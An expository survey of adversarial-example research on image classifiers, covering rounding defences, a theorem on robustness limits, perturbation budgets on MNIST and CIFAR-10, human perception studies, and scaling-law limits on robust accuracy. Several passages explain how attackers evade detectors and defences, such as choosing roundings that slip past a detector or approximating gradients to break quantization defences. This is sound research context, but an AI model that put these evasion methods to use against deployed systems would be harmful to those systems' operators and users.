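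When Bonnet and colleagues rounded attacks on the EfficientNet-b0 classifier to minimize the L2 norm, 88.0% succeeded, with an average norm of 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale. A detector trained to find hidden signals in images caught 93.3% of the altered images, with a false alarm rate of 5%. When they rounded to avoid detection instead, the success rate was 88.2% and the average norm rose to 0.91, but the detector caught only 20.7%. They report that even the largest of these changes were invisible to the eye. The detector had been trained only on a cruder attack, so a retrained one might do better. Still, an attacker who has to get past a detector has a reason to make a larger change than fooling the classifier requires, because the attack with the smallest norm is not always the hardest to detect.

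### A theorem about images with finitely many bits

These attacks succeed against particular networks. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a limit on how well any possible classifier, including a human, can resist small changes to a stored image.

They consider all images of n by n pixels with h colour values per pixel and b bits per value. A classifier divides these images into classes. They call a class "interesting" if it has at least one image and no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be too big to qualify. For any number c > 0, they prove that fewer than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every possible change to

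2 + c√h n

values. For a colour picture 224 pixels wide, setting the fraction at 1% gives c ≈ 1.63 and a limit of 633 values. So for more than 99% of the images in the class, some change to at most 633 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%, produces a different label.

The proof treats each image as a point and connects two points if their images differ in one value. A known theorem about such networks shows that any set containing at most half the points grows quickly when one adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If many images in a class were more than 633 changes from its edge, adding every image within 633 changes of them would produce a set larger than the class. But every added image would have to belong to the class, which is a contradiction.

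The limit can't be much lower in general. Dai and Gifford give the example of a classifier that labels a picture dark or bright based on the sum of its pixel values. At 224 pixels, at least half of the dark images keep their label no matter which 46 values an attacker changes.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, but it gives equal weight to all possible images, nearly all of which look like random static. Photographs are such a tiny share that every one of them could be among the 1% of exceptions. The title therefore overstates the result if "image" means a photograph. The new label is also not necessarily wrong, since the change may alter what the picture shows.

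The changes don't have to be invisible either. Each of the 633 values can go from black to white, which is enough to draw a figure. Dai and Gifford describe their perturbations as clearly visible, and illustrate them with a line drawing of a parachute laid over a photograph. They apply the theorem to a person who labels pictures on a monitor and leaves static unlabelled. It implies that most of the pictures the person labels are a small change away from being left unlabelled. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matches human judgement should not be robust to every small change.

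The number of bits doesn't appear in the formula for how many values must change. It does matter for the L2 norm, because finer steps give an attacker more intermediate values to use. A second theorem shows that an L2 change of

c + 2n√h / 2ᵇ

is enough for all but a fraction 2e^(−c²/2) of the images in an interesting class. At 8 bits and 224 pixels, the change that suffices for 99% of them is 6.29. Spread evenly, that would be about four steps per value, but it could also be 40 values going from black to white, and the theorem does not determine which.

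For Inception v3's larger pictures the figure is about 7.3, but Carlini and Wagner fooled the network on photographs with changes averaging only 0.32. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why real networks are so fragile. It also isn't informative about the L-infinity norm. As p grows, the Lᵖ norm approaches the L-infinity norm, and both limits approach 1, the full range from black to white.

### Should the standard depend on the file format?

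The smallest change an image file can store depends heavily on the file's precision. The table also gives the L2 change that, according to Dai and Gifford, is enough to change the classification of 99% of the images in an interesting class, calculated for colour images 224 pixels wide.

| Bits per value | Typical use | Smallest stored change | In 8-bit steps | Sufficient L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
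| 1 | Black-and-white scans of text | 1 | 255 | 25.2 |
| 8 | Ordinary photographs | 1/255 | 1 | 6.29 |
| 12 | Medical scans, raw camera files | 1/4,095 | 0.062 | 3.44 |
| 16 | CD audio, some PNG files | 1/65,535 | 0.0039 | 3.27 |

Suppose a hospital switches from storing its scans with 8 bits to storing them with 12. According to the precision argument, the model should ignore any change smaller than 1/255 before the switch, but only changes smaller than 1/4,095 after it. The model would then no longer have to ignore a change of half an old step, even though the patients, the doctors and the model are the same. With 1-bit images, the standard would be too strict, because the model would have to ignore any change short of turning white into black.

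Better precision could be a reason to change the standard if the extra bits contained something relevant, such as a faint shadow on a scan that an 8-bit copy would lose. But then the standard would depend on what the shadow means for the diagnosis. If the last four bits of a 12-bit file were only sensor noise, there would be no reason to change it.

The file format belongs in the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Someone who can only upload 8-bit files can't change a pixel value by half a step, so a developer worried only about that attacker doesn't need to test for such a change. But the correct answer for a slightly altered picture is the same whether or not anyone can upload it.

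### Rounding more coarsely as a defence

If rounding can destroy an attack, a developer might defend a model by rounding its input more coarsely. Reducing each value from 8 bits to 4 leaves 16 levels that are 17 steps apart, including 119 and 136. A pixel with the value 119 then stays at 119 even if an attacker changes it by 8 steps. But a pixel at 120, which would also round to 119, rounds to 136 if the attacker raises it by 8 to 128, so the model receives a change of 17 steps instead of 8.

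As with the camera, rounding does not change the average effect. If pixel values are spread evenly between levels, 8 out of every 17 are close enough to the next level that an 8-step rise moves them up to it. Each of those rises by 17 steps, so the average rise is still 8. Coarse rounding is a better defence when most values already lie on or near a level, as in images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are almost black or almost white.

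*Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* uses coarse rounding to detect attacks. The method compares the model's prediction for the original input with its predictions for simplified copies, and rejects the input if they differ too much. One kind of copy is rounded to 1 bit per pixel for digits or 4 bits per colour value for photographs. The method is effective against a "static adversary", who does not adapt the attack to the defence.

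Attackers who adapt to feature squeezing can get around it. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020) reports that Warren He and colleagues fooled it in 2017 with attacks designed to survive the simplification. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a different defence that reduced the number of bits. Much of that defence's apparent strength came from blocking the attacker's gradient calculations. A rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to move in. An attacker can avoid this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

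*Defensive Quantization When Efficiency Meets Robustness* describes a further problem with rounding inside the network. A perturbation that is small in the image grows from layer to layer until it pushes values into a different rounding level.

Addepalli and colleagues use coarse rounding only during training, so it cannot block an attacker's gradients later. For CIFAR-10, they add random noise of up to 8 to the pixel values of each training picture and round the results to levels 32 apart, so that 120 becomes 112. The training loss penalizes any difference between the network's scores for the original and the coarse copy. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent with 1,000 iterations and a budget of 8/255.

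| Training | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| Coarse copies | 82.4% | 34.4% | 69.4 |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 47.0% | 257.8 |

Training on coarse copies is almost four times as fast as adversarial training, but it gives less protection for about the same loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Rounding contributes little of that protection. When Addepalli and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the coarse copies with copies altered only by random noise of up to 8 steps, the network still classified 31.9% of the attacked pictures correctly.

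## Handwritten digits and budgets large enough to change the digit

Coarse rounding works better on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small, nearly black-and-white pictures of digits, than on photographs. Because the digits contain so little grey, researchers also thought it reasonable to attack MNIST classifiers with budgets that would be enormous for photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 of the brightness range, and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3. Others have used 0.4, or 102 pixel steps, compared with the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. Changes of this size are easy to see, so these budgets can be justified only if they don't change which digit the picture shows.

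### The ink argument

In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues call MNIST images "essentially binary", because each pixel roughly records either ink or no ink. They conclude that a classifier should be able to handle changes "within a range of width 0.5", and add that people can easily read the altered digits. Their budget of 0.25 fits this range, since it lets a pixel move up to 0.25 in either direction.

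The precision argument also applies to MNIST, whose pictures effectively have one bit per pixel. MNIST stores ink as 1 and blank paper as 0. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can lower ink to 0.6 and raise blank paper to 0.4. A program that treats values above 0.5 as ink and the rest as blank still recovers a purely black-and-white original exactly. In general, ink stays at or above 1 − ε and blank paper at or below ε, so the threshold works for any ε below 0.5. Beyond that, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn the whole picture a uniform grey, which would fool any classifier.

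Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes, and a threshold at 0.5 doesn't protect those. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can push any pixel that starts between 0.1 and 0.9 across the threshold. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a network that thresholds its input this way. It classified 98.5% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 64% under attack with a budget of 0.3. The attack could change answers only through the grey pixels, because a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel from 0 or 1 across the threshold.

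Still, 64% is much better than the 0% an ordinary network scored. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 88%, and when they examined its parameters, they found that it had partly learned the same method, with filters that threshold the input. Schott and colleagues therefore doubt that its robustness comes from a better model of what digits look like. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* had already suggested in 2016 that thresholding, a common first step in reading scanned text, might remove almost all the effect of attacks on MNIST.

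### Changing the digit for people

The threshold shows that a program can often recover the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether people still see that digit in the altered picture. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are small changes that alter the oracle label while the model keeps its old answer. If f is the model and O gives the oracle label, an altered version x* of a correctly classified picture x has to meet three conditions:

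f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The new picture also has to show a recognisable digit, so turning a 3 into a scribble doesn't count. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had defined such examples without a size limit. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit because the attack is trivial without one. Given an 8, an attacker could choose any picture of another digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

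Their automated attack compares a test digit with all the training digits from other classes, without using the model. It rotates the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and slants or resizes them, then picks the version closest to the test digit. For L-infinity, it searches only classes that give convincing results, such as 7 or 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards the chosen digit as far as the budget allows.

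The L0 version tries to change as few pixels as possible. It finds the pixels that differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters, and copies each combination of clusters into the original. A generative model trained to produce realistic digits then scores the results for plausibility. This halves the number of changed pixels on average. For example, turning an 8 into a 3 requires erasing part of the loops, but not copying the exact shape of the other person's 3.

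One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 pictures each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
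| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the judges gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. Some of the success rates may be slightly too high. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, also gives a rate of 21% at 0.3, but reports that the judges agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 100 pictures. The 21% may include pictures where the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of the judges chose it. This matters little for the hand-made pictures at 0.4, since 88% of them passed the 70% mark, according to the text.

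The successful L0 attacks by Tramèr and colleagues changed 26 pixels on average, but an earlier study had found that people could read most digits after much larger L0 changes. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) showed original and altered digits to 349 people. The participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 out of 784.

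The results are compatible because the attacks had different aims. Papernot and colleagues changed the pixels that had the most effect on a network, while Tramèr and colleagues tried to change what people saw. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that people can easily read their altered digits, but they had also designed their changes to fool a network, so the remark doesn't show that people could read digits altered in other ways within the same budget. To show that a budget preserves the label, researchers need to look for the change within it that is most likely to mislead people, just as they look for the worst case when they test a model.

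### Can the digit be intact if people see a different one?

By the threshold argument, a budget of 0.4 leaves a black-and-white digit intact, but the judges thought it was usually enough to change the digit. Grey pixels explain only part of this conflict, because an attacker can move them across the threshold. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of pictures that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after thresholding at 0.5.

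A likely reason is that people judge a stroke by its contrast with the surrounding paper, not by whether it is brighter than some fixed level. With a budget of ε, an attacker can draw a new stroke with contrast ε on blank paper. Elsewhere in the picture, the attacker can fade an old stroke to brightness 1 − ε and brighten the paper around it to ε, which reduces the stroke's contrast to 1 − 2ε.

| Budget | Contrast of a new stroke | Lowest contrast of an old stroke |
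|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Above a budget of one third, the new stroke can stand out more than the old one. This may explain why the success rate of hand-made attacks rose from 26% at a budget of 0.3 to 88% at 0.4, although Tramèr and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Thresholding can't determine which digit a picture shows. If someone writes a 7 so faintly that the ink only reaches 0.4, thresholding at 0.5 produces a blank image, but anyone can read the 7. Thresholding does recover the black-and-white picture that the attacker started from, which a bank might want if it suspects someone has altered a cheque. But if the task is to name the digit in the picture, people's reading is the better standard, and it also defines the oracle label.

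The judges' answers are therefore strong evidence against using the ink argument to justify 0.4. They are weaker evidence about Goodfellow and colleagues' budget of 0.25, because Tramèr and colleagues tested nothing below 0.3. Even at 0.3, only a fifth to a quarter of the attacks changed the digit, but in those cases an ordinary robustness test would count a model as wrong for changing its answer to match.

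### A guarantee of the wrong answer

In 2019 Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied rounding) trained an MNIST classifier and proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would make it assign a label other than the original.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on their altered digits. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human judges on 60% of these examples according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

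These scores are almost exactly what a model would get if it never changed its answer. The judges saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the original label was still right for 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the model's answer stays the same. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls this standard "constant-in-the-ball", where the ball is the set of all inputs within the budget. The alternative, "exact-in-the-ball", requires the model to give the true label of every input in the ball, and researchers have studied it much less.

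Other robust models had the same problem. The next table compares ordinary robust accuracy, which assumes that the original label still holds, with the share of successfully changed digits on which the model agreed with people. Both scores are for a budget of 0.3. ABS is a classifier by Schott and colleagues that learns what each digit looks like and chooses the one that best accounts for the picture.

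| Model | Robust accuracy by the original labels | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| ABS with thresholded input | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The second column is based on only 21 pictures, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven correct answers. A different ordinary network got none right at 0.3 in Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier experiment. The gap is more convincing at 0.4, where the ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of 37 changed digits and the other three networks agreed on 8% to 18%.

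Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on changed digits, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against perturbations of 0.3, but at that size it was already more likely than an ordinary network to miss a changed digit.

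Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern using 100 of the hand-made digits. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 raised their network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on the hand-made digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

### Why no budget solves both problems

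Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to the way researchers measure distance. They call a distance d aligned with the oracle if, for every picture x, all pictures with the same label are closer to x than any picture with a different label:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

L-infinity is badly misaligned with how people read digits. Two people's 3s rarely overlap exactly, so at least one pixel is usually ink in one and blank in the other, and the distance between them is close to 1. But an attacker may need a change of only 0.4 to turn one of those 3s into another digit. (Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.)

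For a given picture x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a different digit. Suppose that x is a 3 and ε*(x) is 0.35. Dimming all its ink from 1 to 0.55 is a larger change, 0.45, but the picture still shows a 3. A developer who trains a model to resist changes to x then has these choices:

- With a budget of 0.3, the training covers neither picture, so the model may misread the dimmed 3. It can still be too sensitive.
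- With a budget of 0.4, the training teaches the model to answer "3" for the picture that has become a different digit, so it is too invariant. The dimmed 3 is still not covered.
- With a budget of 0.45, the training covers the dimmed 3, but also includes more pictures that no longer show a 3.

So any budget large enough to cover the dimmed 3 also requires wrong answers. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to convert than others, but setting a different budget for each original picture wouldn't help here, because both altered pictures come from the same 3.

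The argument doesn't imply that every model must make one of these mistakes, since a model could read both pictures correctly, as people do. But a robustness test at 0.4 would count that model's correct answer as a failure. The argument also doesn't explain why training with a budget below 0.1 did harm, since a budget that small can turn few digits into other digits. The harm seems to come from how networks generalise from their training.

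### How a model can be too robust and still score well

The certified classifier did well on ordinary tests even though it ignores changes to the digit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is unusually tidy, with only centred, upright digits and hardly any that fall between two classes. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and still does when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.4.

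They illustrate the problem with a simplified task. One feature determines the correct answer and has a value of +0.5 or −0.5. Another, with a value of +1 or −1, has no bearing on the answer but usually has the same sign as the first in the dataset. If the signs match 95% of the time, a model that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 95% for any budget below 1. But an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can reverse the first feature, and with it the correct answer, without changing the model's answer, so the model's accuracy under attack is zero by the oracle's standard.

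Goodfellow's comparison of distances in MNIST has a similar weakness, because it measures only digits that people wrote. The closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart in L-infinity distance, which seems to leave plenty of room for a budget of 0.3. But an attacker can create images that lie between the written digits, and some of those already look like a different digit.

### Proposed remedies

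Tramèr and colleagues recommend choosing budgets more carefully, but they doubt that this will be enough, because they found harm even at small budgets. They also tried augmentation, slightly rotating and shifting each training digit in ways that should not change its label, before attacking it. This made it harder for the networks to become robust to large changes, and they agreed with people more often. At large budgets, though, they still did worse than an ordinary network.

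Rauter and colleagues instead trained a network on both kinds of adversarial example. They generated 500 invariance-based examples with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. The network reached a robust accuracy of 79.0% and agreed with people on 71.0% of the hand-made digits. Adversarial training alone had given 88.9% and 57.9%, so training on both kinds improved agreement with people but reduced robust accuracy.

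The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on the same kind of examples with labels supplied by the algorithm, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, it fell only to 95.0%. Extending the method to other datasets is therefore expensive, because a program can't reliably detect when the digit has changed and people have to label the examples.

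Another option is to return to small budgets. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) does this on the grounds that the original problem concerned imperceptible changes and that conventional budgets now go well beyond them. Small budgets exclude most changes that alter the digit, but they do not test whether a model can handle visible changes that leave the digit the same.

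### From digits to photographs

The ink argument doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate values matter and no single threshold separates an object from its background. A budget of 0.4 can change most digits, but we can't infer from this whether a budget of 8/255 can change a photograph's label. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had trained models to withstand large changes. They expect the same trade-off to appear on other tasks as models become more robust.

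The mismatch between distance and meaning also occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and compared it with imperceptible random noise of the same norm. A classifier's prediction should change for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet an L2 budget allows either both changes or neither. The same problem arises whenever the object is small, because covering it takes only a small L2 change.

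Some evidence suggests that photograph classifiers can also be too invariant. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer the same. At an L2 norm of 16, or about 74 pixel steps per value if spread evenly, the classifier still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence. A second network recognised only 48.5% of the pictures, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the classifier. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack.

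Most of Borji's pictures become coloured noise instead of another object, so they don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance-based example. The changes are also about nine times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes closer to that budget, of 25/255 and 32/255, altered what people saw in CIFAR-10 pictures.

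## The 8/255 budget: whether people see it and whether it keeps the label

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8/255, or eight pixel steps. Researchers who use this budget often assume that the change is invisible, or at least that the correct label stays the same. Tests on people have since shown many exceptions to both assumptions.

### How eight steps became the usual budget

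Mądry and colleagues used the 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10 in 2017, when they introduced adversarial training with projected gradient descent. To compare a new defence with theirs, researchers had to attack it with changes of the same size. RobustBench then adopted the same budget for its L-infinity ranking of CIFAR-10 models. This gave researchers another reason to keep it, since it is hard to predict a model's rank at 8/255 from its score at 6/255.

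Mądry and colleagues limited the changes to keep the images perceptually similar, but they did not test at what point viewers stop seeing them as similar, and their argument does not favour eight steps over six or ten. In the same paper, they allowed changes of 0.3 of the brightness range to handwritten digits. That is almost ten times as much, and plainly visible, so they can't have meant that every permitted change must be invisible.

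The precision argument doesn't justify 8/255 either, since it only covers changes of up to one pixel step. An attacker allowed eight steps could take a photograph of a plain grey wall, brighten a shape on it by eight steps and darken the wall around it by eight. The shape would differ from its surroundings by 16 steps, or about 6% of the brightness range.

### A survey of 330 people

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online to find out how often they notice perturbations of different sizes. Each participant first saw an unaltered photograph next to one attacked at 8/255, and then a second pair with an attack at 1/255, to show how hard the task could be. The participants then judged whether each of 50 bird photographs, all 224 pixels wide, was perturbed. The 50 consisted of ten photographs in five versions: the original and attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

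People almost always missed the attacks at 1/255. They spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

The last figure needs a check, because four in five of the photographs were perturbed. A participant who guessed this and answered at random in that proportion would call 80% of the 8/255 photographs perturbed without seeing anything wrong with them. The usual check is the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered photographs that people call perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot this rate on a graph but don't give the number.

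The answers at 1/255 are a reasonable substitute for answers on the originals. A change this small is so hard to see that people should call those photographs perturbed about as often as they do the originals. They almost always missed the 1/255 attacks, so the false-alarm rate was probably low, and most of the 80% reflects real detection.

The survey made detection easier than it would be in everyday life. Its two examples showed participants what to look for, and each photograph came in five versions, so someone who remembered a cleaner version could use it for comparison.

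### Two studies with lower figures

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, add perturbations to people's photographs so that image generators cannot learn to imitate them. The method is of little use if it visibly spoils the photographs, so they tested whether 26 volunteers could see the perturbations. At each budget, every volunteer saw 30 high-resolution pictures of faces next to the originals and said which picture in each pair was perturbed, or that both were the same. They answered correctly 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

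Xu and colleagues regard 35% as chance level because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained a perturbed picture, so "the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would score zero.

How often people really saw the change therefore depends on what they did when they saw nothing. Let p be the share of pairs in which they saw it, and g the probability that they picked the right picture when they didn't. At 8/255,

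p + (1 − p) g = 0.608

If people always answered "the same" when they saw no change, g is 0 and p, the share of pairs in which people saw the change, is 61%. If they instead chose at random among all three answers, p is 41%, and if they always guessed between the two pictures, p is 22%. A count of the "same" answers would narrow this range.

The lowest detection rate comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking models that answer questions about pictures. Viewers judged 50 photographs, half of them perturbed, without a side-by-side original. At 8/255, they spotted 27.4% of the perturbed photographs and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the unaltered ones. At 16/255, they spotted 42% and wrongly flagged 2%.

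| Study | Pictures | Task | Result at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds, 224 pixels wide | Judge single pictures after seeing examples | Over 80% of perturbed pictures spotted |
| Xu and colleagues | High-resolution faces | Compare with the original | 60.8% of pairs answered correctly |
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs of varied subjects | Judge single pictures, half of them unaltered | 27.4% of perturbed pictures spotted, 6.9% false alarms |

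### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 27.4% and over 80% could come from differences in how cautiously people answer. Someone who says "perturbed" only when certain will identify a smaller share of the perturbed pictures than someone with equally good eyes who says it more readily.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates ability from caution. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer some impression of how altered it looks, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the viewer answers "perturbed" whenever the impression is stronger than some cutoff. Ability is the distance between the average impressions from altered and unaltered pictures, in standard deviations:

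d′ = z(share of perturbed pictures spotted) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For Zhao and colleagues' viewers at 8/255, d′ is about −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88. It would be zero if they had seen nothing. At 16/255, d′ rises to about 1.85. Judging only by the rise from 27.4% to 42% would understate how much easier the larger changes were to see, because the viewers had also become more cautious.

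Caution can't explain the whole gap, though. At a d′ of 0.88, viewers who spotted 80% of the perturbed pictures would also call about 48% of the unaltered ones perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka's participants probably had far fewer false alarms, so the changes must have been easier for them to see.

The examples and repeated photographs in Redgrave and Czajka's survey are one likely reason. The attacks also differed, and a shared budget doesn't make two attacks equally visible. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 photographs, ten from each of four attacks, all perturbed at 16/255. They told the participants that half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. People picked 84% of the photographs from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from Zhao and colleagues' improved version of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick 20,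 these figures are useful only for ranking the attacks, but the differences are large.

Attacks use different amounts of their budget. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, their own attack changed values by about 10 of the 16 permitted steps on average, compared with 14 for AnyAttack and 15 for SSA-CWA. Yet people picked AnyAttack's pictures more often than SSA-CWA's, so the pattern of the changes must matter as well as their average size.

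Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the content of the picture. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, compared an attack spread evenly over the picture with one confined to areas of complex detail. To find those areas, they calculated the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which is zero in a patch of uniform grey and higher where many different values occur. They showed 35 people pairs of pictures for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. The participants nearly always recognised identical pairs. When one picture had been attacked, they mistook the pair for identical much more often if the changes were confined to detailed areas than if they were spread evenly.

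Neither attack had a limit of 8/255, so the experiment gives no detection rate for that budget. But it does show why a single rate would be misleading. A pattern that disappears in foliage can stand out against a clear sky, and many bird photographs have a plain or blurred background. An attack confined to part of the picture also tends to need larger changes there, so a perturbation with a larger L-infinity norm can be harder to see.

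Resolution may partly explain why people comparing faces side by side did worse than people judging single pictures of birds. In a high-resolution photograph, a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel is very fine on the screen. None of the three detection studies used CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Enlarging such a picture makes each pixel visible as a block, which could expose the perturbation, but the original looks blocky too. We therefore can't assume that the detection rates for larger photographs apply to CIFAR-10, the dataset that made this budget standard.

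### Smaller budgets and papers that avoid "imperceptible"

Some recent papers use 8/255 without calling it invisible. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides 216,000 attacked images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Compared with the originals, the images attacked at 8/255 averaged 0.85 on SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, and 0.09 on LPIPS, a learned measure that equals 0 for identical pictures. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the perturbations imperceptible, because a low distortion score does not show that people fail to notice the change.

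In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) call their 8/255 perturbations "small but not invisible". Measured by LPIPS, the changes are comparable to cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it. People can see them in a minority of pictures if they look closely. Xu and colleagues used 4/255 for their main experiments because people would be less likely to notice it.

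Redgrave and Czajka go further and suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. They consider smaller perturbations more dangerous, especially where human operators could spot a visible one. This is a good reason to test small budgets for systems whose images people check. But many systems process images that no one looks at, and there a visible attack works as well as an invisible one.

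The choice of budget can also decide which defence looks best. The table compares standard adversarial training with Redgrave and Czajka's method, which does not perturb the parts of each training picture that matter most for classifying it. It gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that a WideResNet-34 network classified correctly after each kind of training.

| Attack budget | Standard adversarial training | Important parts left unperturbed |
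|---|---|---|
| None | 83.85 | 86.07 |
| 1/255 | 80.07 | 81.26 |
| 2/255 | 75.96 | 75.73 |
| 4/255 | 66.31 | 63.04 |
| 8/255 | 45.52 | 36.50 |

Redgrave and Czajka's method is slightly better at 1/255 and nine points worse at 8/255. A developer who rejects the larger budget because people can see the perturbations would therefore choose a different network from one who keeps it.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

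Even if people can see a perturbation of 8/255, it is still a fair test as long as the correct label stays the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the correct label often changes. They had set out to explain why ten years of research had not solved CIFAR-10, a simple dataset. Ordinary classifiers label nearly all of its pictures correctly, but the best robust accuracy at 8/255 was then about 71%.

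One possible answer was that the networks were too small or had too little training data. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss L:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. The formula also adjusts for the quality of the synthetic pictures. If they were as good as real ones, the fitted values would be A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

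Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. Doing both multiplies the computation by more than 350.

To turn the loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

With unlimited network size and data, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy reaches 1.2575 − 0.360 = 0.898, or about 90%. Getting close to that accuracy would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors.

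They also used the formula to better balance network size and training data. Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, including repeats. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test pictures and 73.71% of those attacked with AutoAttack, the latter almost three percentage points above the previous best.

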